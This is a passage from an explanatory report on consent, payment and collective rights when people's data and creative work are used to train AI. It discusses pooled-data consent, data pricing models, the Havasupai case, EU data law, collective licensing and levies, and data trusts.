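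When giving their reasons, about half of those sharing with people mentioned the benefit to others, compared with about a quarter of those sharing with AI. Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Many people in both groups feared that someone would use their advice out of context.

Song and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to contribute, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. Receiving credit scored 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the other. Being able to correct, restrict or withdraw the material scored 6.03 and 5.26. Yet some participants in both groups wanted to stay anonymous, including one who was happy to share but "did not want my name attached". An employer could satisfy both wishes by recording internally who contributed what and rewarding people accordingly, without showing their names to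 users.

These participants, unlike Meta's employees, could read what the system had extracted before they agreed to anything, and they made few corrections. But they could check only what they already knew, at least tacitly, like the nurses with a draft of the warning sign.

### What wages already pay for

An employer can reply that it has already bought the expertise, since chatting with customers is the work it pays agents to do. US law largely supports this position. It gives the employer the copyright in what its staff write and, as Cullen and colleagues explain, generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates. The employer probably also paid for some of the training that made its best agents good. And the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied benefited agents as well as the company, since customers treated agents better and fewer new agents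 quit.

This argument is weakest on what the wage paid for. Until recently, a firm that wanted to keep using an agent's skill with angry customers had to keep employing her, so her wage was closer to rent than to a purchase price. She agreed to that wage when nobody could copy her skill, and if she knew about the recordings, she had probably heard that they were for quality assurance. Cullen and colleagues add that when lawmakers wrote the copyright rule, they had in mind output like reports and designs, not a log of every click. The employer's argument is much stronger for people who took the job knowing that it included training an AI, provided they were in a position to ask for more pay.

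Some economists and lawyers would go further and give workers rights in their expertise. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for expertise among nine policies to encourage AI that makes human skill more valuable. The Hamilton Project, which publishes economic policy proposals, wants to discourage what it calls "expertise theft". The legal scholar Ajunwa calls it "captured capital", meaning the coercive collection of workers' data to automate their jobs. If workers had such a right, a firm would have to ask them before training AI on their expertise, so Meta's staff would not have needed a petition.

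A right in expertise itself would cause problems, though. Expertise consists largely of methods, which copyright deliberately leaves free for anyone to use. If an agent owned her way of calming customers, she might be able to stop a colleague from adopting it. If her contract gave that right to her employer, she might not be able to use the skill in her next job. A narrower right over the use of recordings to train AI would avoid both problems.

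It would still matter who held that right. If each worker held her own, she could end up with Dana's $8. *Data Rights for Workers* makes the related point that data protection law, which legislators designed around individual consumers, would do little for workers even if it covered them. The most promising version is a right that workers hold together and negotiate along with their wages. Its drawback, which the table leaves out, is that a union could also refuse every offer. The new agents who had most to gain from the assistant would then have to learn the job more slowly without it.

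## Why individual consent does not cover what pooled data reveals

A union that owns its members' recordings can refuse on behalf of all of them, but most contributors get, at best, an individual consent form. Suppose the developer had sent such a form to each of the hundred nurses before training its model and left out the notes of anyone who refused.

### What a valid yes requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions for valid consent to the use of personal data. The person must know what she is agreeing to, agree freely, agree to a specified purpose, and be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed. Medical researchers work under much the same conditions. All four conditions are hard to meet when an insight emerges from many people's pooled data.

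The developer can tell a nurse that it will train a language model on her notes, but it cannot tell her what patterns the model will learn, because nobody knows yet. Besides the warning sign, the model might learn that nurses whose notes grow shorter and stop mentioning patients' relatives tend to resign within three months. That would be an emergent inference, meaning an insight about the contributors themselves, and a manager could use it to decide whom to pass over for promotion. A nurse might gladly contribute to the first finding but not the second, and no consent form could specify in advance which of them her notes would support.

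Specifying a purpose helps. "Finding signs that patients are getting worse," for example, covers the warning sign without describing it and rules out the resignation pattern. But purposes tend to be broad. The European Data Protection Board (2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lets scientists ask for "broad consent" to an area of research when they don't yet know their exact purposes. The alternative is dynamic consent, in which researchers return with new requests as the work goes on. That suits a new study, but a developer would have to make an unforeseen finding before asking anyone about it.

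People who withdraw consent can take back their notes, but not what others have learned from the pooled data. A nurse who changes her mind can have her notes deleted, and the developer could even retrain the model without them, but the doctors who have learned to watch for unfinished lunches will go on doing so. Withdrawing consent also does not make the earlier use unlawful under the GDPR.

The remaining condition is that consent be given freely. A nurse may find it hard to refuse her employer, but even without pressure, her refusal would almost never change the model's findings.

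### Forty refusals that change nothing

Since any 60 sets of notes are enough, 40 nurses can refuse with no effect, and the 41st refusal blocks the finding. One nurse's choice matters only if exactly 40 of her 99 colleagues refuse. If each colleague refuses independently with probability r, the chance of that is

[99! / (40! × 59!)] × r<sup>40</sup> × (1 − r)<sup>59</sup>.

| Chance that each colleague refuses | Chance that one nurse's choice decides the outcome |
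|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 600 trillion |
| 25% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 40% | 1 in 12 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 |

Refusing keeps her own sentences out of a model that might repeat them, but it doesn't protect her from the resignation pattern (assume that finding it also takes 60 sets of notes). The hospital has everyone's notes for ordinary ward business, so it can apply the pattern to the 40 who refused as easily as to the 60 who agreed.

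In a larger pool, the share of people who need to agree can be tiny, because detecting a statistical pattern takes a certain number of records, not a certain fraction of the population. If a hospital group employed 10,000 similar nurses, records from 60 would still be enough, and blocking the finding would take 9,941 refusals.

Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014). Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few customers had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out which purchases set those women apart, then looked for the same purchases in other customers' records. By disclosing their own pregnancies, the women on the registry had helped Target infer the pregnancies of women who had told it nothing. Barocas and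 Nissenbaum point out that refusing to share data protects people less as those who do consent come closer to being a representative sample.

### What happens to the price of privacy

If refusing achieves so little, people should be willing to sell their data for very little, and two groups of economists have shown how far the price can fall. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that wants to estimate some trait of each of its users. The traits are correlated, so one user's record also improves the estimate of the others. The platform offers each user a price, and she accepts if it covers the privacy she loses by selling. But she compares selling with not selling, given what everyone else does. Her price is therefore

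p<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> × (what the platform knows about her if she sells − what it knows if she does not),

where v<sub>i</sub> is the value she puts on keeping her trait completely private. Whatever other people have already given away drops out of the calculation.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone has the same trait, each record measures it with random error as large as the trait's natural variation, and each person values complete privacy at $100. One record removes half of the platform's uncertainty, two remove two-thirds, and n remove n/(n + 1). The last seller's record therefore removes only a further 1/(n(n + 1)), and since the users are alike, the platform pays each of them the last seller's price.

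| People who sell | Share of the uncertainty removed | Privacy each person loses | Price each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 67% | $66.67 | $16.67 |
| 10 | 91% | $90.91 | $0.91 |
| 100 | 99% | $99.01 | $0.01 |

Now suppose that complete knowledge of a person is worth only $60 to the platform. It would not buy one record alone, because it would have to pay $50 for knowledge worth $30. From a hundred people, it gets knowledge worth about $5,940 for a total of 99 cents, and together they lose about $9,900 worth of privacy. Everybody sells, although each person values her privacy more than the platform values knowing about her.

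Something like this can happen even when the traits are not identical. With two people, once the correlation between their traits passes about 0.85, the platform pays less for both records than it would for one. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that shutting the market down can leave users and platforms better off overall.

The hundred people could instead all hold out. If nobody else sold, each would want $50, so none would accept a penny. But the model assumes that when selling and holding out are both stable outcomes, the platform gets the one it prefers. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) considers a buyer without that advantage, who approaches people one at a time. In the example, the first person would get $50, the second $16.67, the third $8.33 and so on. The hundred people would get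 $99 in total, a hundred times as much as before but still about a hundredth of what they lose.

Bergemann and his co-authors study a different market, in which an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that uses it to set prices. They too find that each consumer is paid only for the information she adds. If the intermediary removes identities, the payment per person falls towards zero as the number of consumers grows, and the total payment never exceeds a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. If it keeps identities, the payment per person does not fall to zero, because each consumer is the only source of the information specific to her. Anonymising is therefore more profitable in their basic model. It protects people from personalised prices but removes most of their bargaining power.

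Acemoglu and his co-authors propose, as one remedy, a mediator that transforms each person's data so that it no longer reveals anything about other people. This might work for a platform interested in individual tastes. It would be useless for the nurses' notes, because the warning sign is what the notes have in common.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The models leave out how a finding can affect a group as a whole. In 1990 the council of the Havasupai, a small tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon, authorised researchers from Arizona State University to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread among its members. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* recounts that about 100 people gave blood that June. The researchers found no link and dropped the project in 1991 without telling the tribe. They kept collecting blood until 1994, and used samples to study schizophrenia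 and inbreeding.

The Havasupai consent form said the samples would be used to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had talked to people only about diabetes. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* argues that this wording would permit the additional studies, but that a form is only evidence of what the two parties agreed to, not the whole agreement. The geneticist in charge said she had obtained permission for wider genetic research, according to the New York Times report in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

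Other research on the samples examined where the tribe's ancestors had migrated from, and contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins. The plaintiffs' *Tilousi opening brief* (2008) alleged that the research violated deeply held religious and spiritual beliefs. Members could suffer this harm without giving blood, because a theory about where the Havasupai came from is about every member, just as the resignation pattern is about the nurses who refused.

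Removing people's names would not have helped either. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, a 2011 article, explains that US regulators did not count research on samples stripped of personal details as human subjects research. It warns that a group can still suffer stigma if the samples are labeled with the group's name. A study of Havasupai migration has to keep that label.

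The university settled on 20 April 2010, agreeing to pay 41 tribe members a total of $700,000, or about $17,000 each (Mello and Wolf 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*). It also agreed to return the samples. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the consent had covered the later studies.

This case differs somewhat from the nurses' because the researchers knew they wanted to study schizophrenia before they did it, and could have gone back and asked for consent. Better individual consent would have prevented much of the wrong, but not all of it. If a few dozen members had agreed to a migration study, everyone else would still have had to live with the result.

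### What European law treats as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect.

The law covers an inference about a person but mostly does not cover a general finding. A nurse's note about a patient is personal data, at least in the hospital's hands. The warning sign is not personal data, because it describes how often patients of a certain kind get worse and identifies none of them. The resignation pattern is not personal data either while it remains a general statement. Once the hospital uses it to mark a particular nurse as likely to leave, that mark is personal data about her, whether or not she agreed to the training.

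Under the draft, data can safely be considered anonymous if it passes three tests: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about her, or infer something about her in particular. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI* explains that the third test concerns conclusions about an identified individual that affect her rights, not conclusions that come merely from population data. Totals can still fail this test. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a company that publishes its six engineers' combined pay, €550,000. Anyone who knows that five of them together earn €480,000 can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

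Data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the nurses' case, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, and they are personal data for the institute only if it could identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify them would count instead. A developer that chooses its own purposes might therefore fall outside the GDPR where a contractor would not. The hospital would still need a legal basis for anonymising the records.

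Companies that collect web pages for AI training often rely on "legitimate interest" rather than consent as their legal basis, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They must show that they have such an interest, that they need the data for it, and that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The rules for health data are stricter. For research using health data, the EDPB (2026) looks for a law that authorises the use or, failing that, the patients' explicit consent.

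These rules are still changing. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* notes that the public consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data might not count as personal even if somebody could use it to identify a person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states would keep the present definition but allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. At that point the European Parliament had not settled its own position, which it must do before negotiations on the final text can start.

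The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that people have too little control over what organisations infer about them, even where the GDPR applies. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and how reliable the method is. The person could then challenge the inference.

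Unlike consent, this right would protect a nurse whether she had agreed or refused. The hospital would have to explain why the length of her notes should affect her promotion, and it would probably struggle. The Havasupai would have gained less from this right, because nobody used the migration theory to decide anything about a particular member, and their complaint was not that the method was unreliable.

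### Findings that may need nobody's consent

Someone could accept all of this and conclude that the warning sign never needed the nurses' consent, because it reveals nothing about any nurse and might save patients. If 41 nurses had refused, perhaps because the form arrived during a pay dispute, the hospital would have lost the sign and some patients might have died as a result. A stricter rule requiring everyone to agree would be unworkable. Even if each nurse were 99 per cent likely to say yes, all hundred would agree only 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand nurses would almost never all agree.

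Refusals can also make findings worse for the people who refuse. If the night staff all refused, the hospital might miss a sign that appears only at night. Bergemann and his co-authors show that one person's data can help others, for example by letting them correct a shared error, and that a market may supply too little such data.

Medical research after the Havasupai case gives some support to this worry. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land. The Navajo Nation had already suspended genetic research in 2002 over separate incidents, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) warns that Indigenous people may miss the benefits of personalised medicine. Most of the people Garrison interviewed about the case's effect on research saw no direct impact on their own work. Any change they reported was towards asking for broad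 consent or avoiding Indigenous communities, neither of which gives a community more say over what researchers find.

The argument is right about the warning sign, but it relies on knowing that a finding is harmless, and nobody knows that when the nurses hand over their notes. The same notes also produced the resignation pattern, and a developer could not have promised to find only the warning sign.

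But the hospital could have promised not to use the notes to judge its staff. It could do so without foreseeing any particular finding, and the promise would protect all hundred nurses, no matter how many had signed the form. Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend something similar, citing medicine, where an ethics board decides what researchers may ask of people before anyone sees a consent form. With safeguards like these, it seems acceptable to search the notes for signs of illness without asking every nurse, though the patients whose illnesses the notes describe have a stronger claim to be asked.

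Limits on use offer less protection when the harm comes from the finding itself. Once researchers had published a theory of where the Havasupai came from, there was no further use to forbid. Researchers who want a tribe's blood are asking for its help, and the tribe can refuse without stopping anyone from studying old bones or languages. It can therefore refuse even if no group should have a veto over facts, including facts about its own origins. A single donor cannot make that decision for the other members, so the tribe has to make it.

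## Collective licences and levies for AI training

Unlike the Havasupai, writers and musicians have no council that can act for all of them, but many belong to a collecting society, which sells permission to use its members' work and shares out the money. A café owner who wants to play music can't write to every songwriter, so she buys a single licence, called a collective licence, from the society. Several groups now want AI developers to buy one too.

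### How a collecting society works

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call these societies "uniquely equipped" to help creators and publishers earn money from their rights as AI develops. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, a US body that sells such licences and so has an interest in the answer. A society's work has four steps:

1. Rightsholders give the society a mandate to license certain uses of their works.
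2. The society sets a tariff, a standard price for each kind of user, often a percentage of revenue.
3. Licensees report which works they used, or the society monitors this itself.
4. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members, usually in proportion to use.

The third step, dividing the money, is the hard one for AI training. A radio station can list the songs it played, so royalties can be divided in proportion to plays. A developer could list the works it trained on, but the list would not show which of them mattered to the model's answers, and the scores that estimate this are too unreliable to base payments on. A society that licenses training therefore has to use a cruder measure, such as the number of works or words.

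A collecting society can give its members bargaining power. The Reuters Institute heard that OpenAI seems to sign one news deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, so a small publisher that negotiates alone may not get a meeting.

### Voluntary, extended and statutory licences

Collective licences come in three legal forms, which differ mainly in what happens to people who never joined the society.

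| | Voluntary | Extended | Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose works it covers | Members' works | All works of a certain kind, unless the owner opts out | All works of a certain kind |
| Who sets the terms | The society and the licensee | The society and the licensee | The government |
| Whether an owner can refuse | Yes, by not joining | Yes, by opting out | Usually not |

Voluntary licences need no new law, and several societies have launched them. In September 2025, STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The Copyright Clearance Center's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* describes a licence for organisations that train models for outside use. In Britain, three bodies representing authors and publishers planned an opt-in licence for books, journals and magazines, according to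 Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law*.

Take-up of collective licences for AI training has been slow. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part article on the publisher's law blog, quotes a 2025 EU survey that found them "rare in the EU". Small and independent creators often don't know about these licences or lack the time to join. A developer that buys one still has no permission to use the works in its training data that the licence doesn't cover.

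Swedish lawmakers faced a version of this problem in the early 1960s, when more and more rightsholders belonged to no collecting society. *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024), a lecture at Queen Mary University of London, calls this the "outsider problem". The lawmakers let an agreement between a society and a user cover outsiders too. EU law lets member states do this where asking each owner for permission would be impractical. Spain published a draft decree to allow such agreements for AI in November 2024, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner opted out. As Wolters Kluwer points out, it did not explain how they could do that with a model already trained on the work.

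Under a statutory licence, the government sets the price and developers don't need permission from rightsholders. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), written for news publishers, calls this form "generally disfavored". In India, a government working paper of December 2025 proposes a similar scheme, in which developers would pay a compulsory share of revenue for training and collecting societies would pass the money on to registered rightsholders (Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*).

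Nordic collecting societies may be charging for uses that a copyright exception already permits for free. Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether licensing such uses complies with the EU's rules for collecting societies. The answer depends on how much of AI training the exceptions cover.

### Whether training needs a licence

In the United States, the dispute is about fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its models on books it had bought, but not to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims.

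Other American cases are still open, including one in which news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million articles. In September 2026 the companies asked the judge to end the case. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case*, reports that, according to filings, 20 million chat logs contained 24 instances of word-for-word copying. The publishers reply that AI companies' software fetches their pages about 1,500 times for every reader it sends them. Both figures could be right, since people can use a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper even when the chatbot doesn't quote it.

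German courts have been harder on developers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German music society, a Munich court found that a model can infringe copyright by memorising its training data. In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a company that generates songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public, and in the songs it produced. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it discards some of the sound. Because the training took place in the United States, they also considered American fair-use law and decided it gave Suno no defence. Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the music.

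The main EU-wide rule is a 2019 exception for text and data mining. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right. Whether this covers generative AI is one of the questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice treats the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still addresses them, and his provisional view is that training is copying that the exception can cover without unreasonable harm to rightsholders. He also thinks a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights if its answer lets readers skip the article or if it gets past a paywall, though anyone may still use the facts (*Google's Gemini can infringe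 press rights in 2 ways*, Rijo, 2026). The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled (*EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, EconoTimes, 2026).

These decisions depend mostly on how a company obtained the works and whether it can extract them from the model. If the Court of Justice follows its adviser, European rightsholders will have little to sell except a promise not to opt out. Opting out is also unreliable, because it has no standard format and many web crawlers ignore it. Extended licences are national and can't override an EU exception, so they can cover only works whose owners have opted out of the exception. An author who wants no part in AI would then have to opt out twice, first from the exception and then from the licence.

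### Yahoo and the Internet Licensing Collective

The newest voluntary scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, avoids much of this argument by charging for answers. More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the non-profit in November 2026. Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that the collective's first customer is Yahoo, for an AI search tool called Scout.

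Yahoo pays one fee for access to everything in the collective. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not disclose the amount, but told Guaglione (2026), for *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, that it is a percentage of revenue, which rises as revenue grows. This makes it cheaper for new companies to start. Leeds told Digiday earlier that the collective plans to keep a cut.

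The payout depends on how much of a publisher's content the tool uses, what it uses it for, and whether it names the source. An AI product that only checks a fact against an article might owe the publisher less than one that displays detailed election results and credits the news agency, in an example quoted by Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*. A rule of this kind can be written as

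payment to i = (F − C) × w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>u<sub>j</sub>,

where F is the fee, C is what the collective keeps, u<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the tool used publisher i's content, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight for that kind of use. The sum runs over all publishers.

Suppose F is $100,000, C is $10,000, and a fact check earns one point while a displayed and credited use earns five (the collective's actual weights may be quite different). Scout displays a news agency's reports 2,000 times and checks facts against a local paper 8,000 times. The agency has 10,000 points and the paper 8,000, so each point is worth $5. The agency gets $50,000 and the paper $40,000, although Scout consulted the paper four times as often.

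Such a rule is workable because software can record which pages the tool looks up, as in the Danish publishers' deal with ProRata. But a company that doesn't want to pay can decline to take part, and the collective's defence against this is mainly technical. WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), which uses the collective's earlier name, reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, three large firms that deliver web pages, have agreed to use the collective's standard to check the programs that visit sites.

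On the day of the launch, Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate can't yet be checked, because there is only one customer and the fee is undisclosed.

### Open Future's proposal for a European fund

Open Future, a European think tank, argues that no licensing market can cover most of the content that models learn from. Its proposal, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), would replace individual permission with a levy on income. A levy is a charge set by law whose proceeds go to a class of people.

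A company would owe the charge once it commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company was based or had trained the model. This would avoid a problem that the Suno judges had to study American law to solve. Research would be exempt. Developing and releasing a model under an open-source licence would also be exempt, until somebody supplied that model commercially.

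The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying model access into a single fund. In return, owners of publicly available content could no longer opt out of training. Owners who wanted to keep a work out of models would have to put it behind a paywall or another access control, but could still license it in the ordinary way. Search tools that look up pages to answer a question would also stay outside the scheme, so a deal like Yahoo's could continue.

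The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors and performers could not waive their claim, which matters because publishers can usually use a standard contract to get writers to sign away any right that can be waived. A fixed share would go to what Open Future calls stewards of public content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

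Open Future does not set the percentages. For example, if companies paid 1 per cent of €10 billion in EU revenue, the fund would take in €100 million. If stewards got 30 per cent of the fund and authors and performers were guaranteed half of the rest, stewards would get €30 million, authors and performers at least €35 million, and publishers and other rightsholders up to €35 million. If ten million people qualified as authors, their guaranteed part would be €3.50 each.

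Several details are undecided, including where to draw the line for open models and how to count use of a model when a company doesn't sell access to it separately. The second presumably refers to models that a company builds into its own search engine or office software, where a good deal of revenue could go uncounted.

The proposal would also remove the right to refuse AI training. A blogger who wants human readers but no AI training can at least try to opt out today, but under this scheme she would have to hide her blog from everyone. Wolters Kluwer thinks that replacing a right to refuse with a right to be paid may be disproportionate, however generous the payment. International copyright law allows exceptions only in certain special cases, where they don't conflict with the normal sale of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A licence broad enough to be useful to developers might fail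 that test. Open Future has a decent reply to the concern about normal sale, which is that any single work in a vast training set earns so little that losing control of that income hardly affects the work's normal sale.

The timing of the charge also helps, because Open Future would collect only when there is revenue. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben argues in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* that requiring payment before training would probably impede innovation. Open Future consulted AI developers, including the French company Mistral, which had called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Developers have an obvious reason to like a predictable percentage that ends the argument over opt-outs.

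### Authors and the companies that own their copyright

Even if a developer pays in full for training text, the people who wrote it may get nothing, because authors commonly transfer their copyright to a publisher, record label or film studio, and the fee goes to whoever holds it. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper by the legal scholar Elena Izyumenko on this problem. Politicians and industry groups often defend payment for training as a human right of creators. The right in the UN covenant that Izyumenko examines belongs to the author of a work, so it is misleading to cite it in support of payments that only a record label receives.

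Open Future's guaranteed share is one answer. An earlier paper, *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023), proposed another, a levy on AI output that would pay for social and cultural funds to improve authors' living and working conditions. Izyumenko finds weaknesses in both levies for culture and a personal right to payment. The trade-off seems hard to avoid. A personal right pays the people whose work developers copied, but only a few euros each. A cultural fund can spend enough on one person to make a difference, but developers may never have copied that person's work.

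### Free training and payment for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans would let developers train on whatever they liked without a licence. Rightsholders who could prove that a model had cost them money would get compensation. This fits the view that a developer owes people for displacing them and not for learning from them. It would also spare developers the expense of finding millions of owners, most of whom have lost nothing.

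The difficulty with Gans's rule is proving the loss. The company that runs Stack Overflow might win a claim, because researchers could measure the site's decline against similar sites. A programmer who had answered questions there for ten years could not show what she had lost or which of several models had caused it, and a lawsuit would cost her far more than she could recover. For people like her, the rule would work much like an exception with no payment.

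A study reported by PYMNTS criticizes copyright exceptions for AI training because they may weaken the incentive to create new works. It ranks exceptions with an opt-out lowest, since developers lose access to some existing works and nobody pays for new ones. Current EU law is close to this opt-out model. The study also faults voluntary licensing for its high costs and for yielding too little training data. Those problems are much of the case for letting developers train first and compensate owners later. Compensation for proven losses would probably suit large publishers, who can afford economists to prove them, while a levy could fund payments to everyone else.

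### People with no work to license

All these schemes are based on copyrighted works, and copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas. A collecting society therefore has nothing to license on behalf of a support agent whose way of calming customers shows only in her chats, or a Meta employee whose mouse movements trained a model. The nurses did write notes, but the hospital probably owns the copyright in them and would receive the fee.

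European law goes further by favouring the person who looks for the pattern. It defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations", which includes the warning sign. Even if the nurses owned their notes, a developer with lawful access could copy them to find the sign, unless the nurses had opted out beforehand.

Payment also depends on how works are used, regardless of what the model makes from them. Under the Internet Licensing Collective's approach, an article can earn more for being shown and credited than for being used to check a fact. That is sensible for news, where a displayed passage may replace a visit to the site. But an emergent insight displays nobody's text. If Scout drew on a thousand pages for a conclusion none of them stated, each page would probably count as a minor use, however valuable the conclusion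 was. Paying a percentage of revenue doesn't penalise insights in this way, but it doesn't reward the people behind them either.

The stewards' share narrows the gap for knowledge that people have given away. Someone who has spent ten years correcting Wikipedia's articles on railways would get no payment from Open Future's fund, but Wikipedia could. Similarly, people whose letters are in a public archive would get nothing, but the archive could be paid. Bot Populi criticises India's proposal for lacking anything similar. The technical standard behind the Internet Licensing Collective includes a voluntary version. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) explains that a website can ask AI companies for a "good faith monetary or in-kind contribution" to its upkeep, a request they are free to ignore.

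None of these schemes covers the nurses, because their notes aren't public. According to Open Future's summary of its plan, a company that trained a model only on hospital records or recordings of its own staff would owe the fund nothing. Lawmakers could extend the charge to every commercial model, whatever its training data. The fund would then have no list of works to divide the money by, and no collecting society to represent people whose contribution was leaving a lunch or asking the time. It could pay for nurses' training, which would at least benefit the profession that supplied the notes, or pay everyone an equal sum as a dividend.

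Current policy is a long way from either collective licences or levies. *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026) observes that the British and European debate concentrates on copyright exceptions with opt-outs and on making developers disclose their training data. The nurses could learn from a disclosure that a model had been trained on their notes. To get anything in return, they would need someone with the authority to negotiate a term for it in the hospital's contract with the developer.

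## Data trusts and consent by a group

A data trust could do that negotiating. Its trustees manage data rights for its members and owe them a duty of loyalty. It could also provide group consent, in which a group gives or refuses permission under an agreed rule and the decision binds its members. If all hundred nurses belonged to one trust that controlled the use of their notes, its trustees could block a finding with one refusal instead of the 41 separate refusals otherwise needed.

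### Trustees and their duty of loyalty

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence adapt the trust, a legal form that goes back to fourteenth-century England. Crusaders who had transferred title to their land before leaving sometimes had no remedy in the ordinary courts when they came home and wanted it back. The court of equity began to provide one, and the law of trusts developed from that remedy.

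Members of a data trust put in rights instead of land. European data protection law lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their data, move it elsewhere and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Few people have the time to use these rights, and one person's request makes little difference to a large company. A trust would pool them as follows:

1. Members authorise the trustees to use their data rights for them.
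2. Written terms state the trust's aims. One trust might favour medical research, another the highest income, and another the lowest risk.
3. The trustees negotiate with companies and researchers, and withdraw data from those who break the terms.
4. Members who come to dislike the terms can switch to another trust.

The duty of loyalty is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Trustees can draw a salary but can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company that makes money from people's data cannot be their trustee, because it also has to serve its shareholders. That would rule out the developer and probably the hospital.

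Switching is harder than step 4 suggests. A note that a patient left half her lunch concerns both the patient and the nurse who wrote it, so it is unclear what a departing nurse could take with her. European law also lets researchers refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair their research.

Competition between trusts creates a different problem. Suppose 60 of the nurses join a trust that approves almost anything for a good price, and the other 40 join one that forbids predictions about staff. The first trust can then sell enough notes to reveal the resignation pattern, and the hospital can apply that pattern to all 100 nurses. Delacroix and Lawrence expect the law to set some limits for every trust, such as a requirement to share certain health data. A ban on certain inferences would also have to cover every trust.

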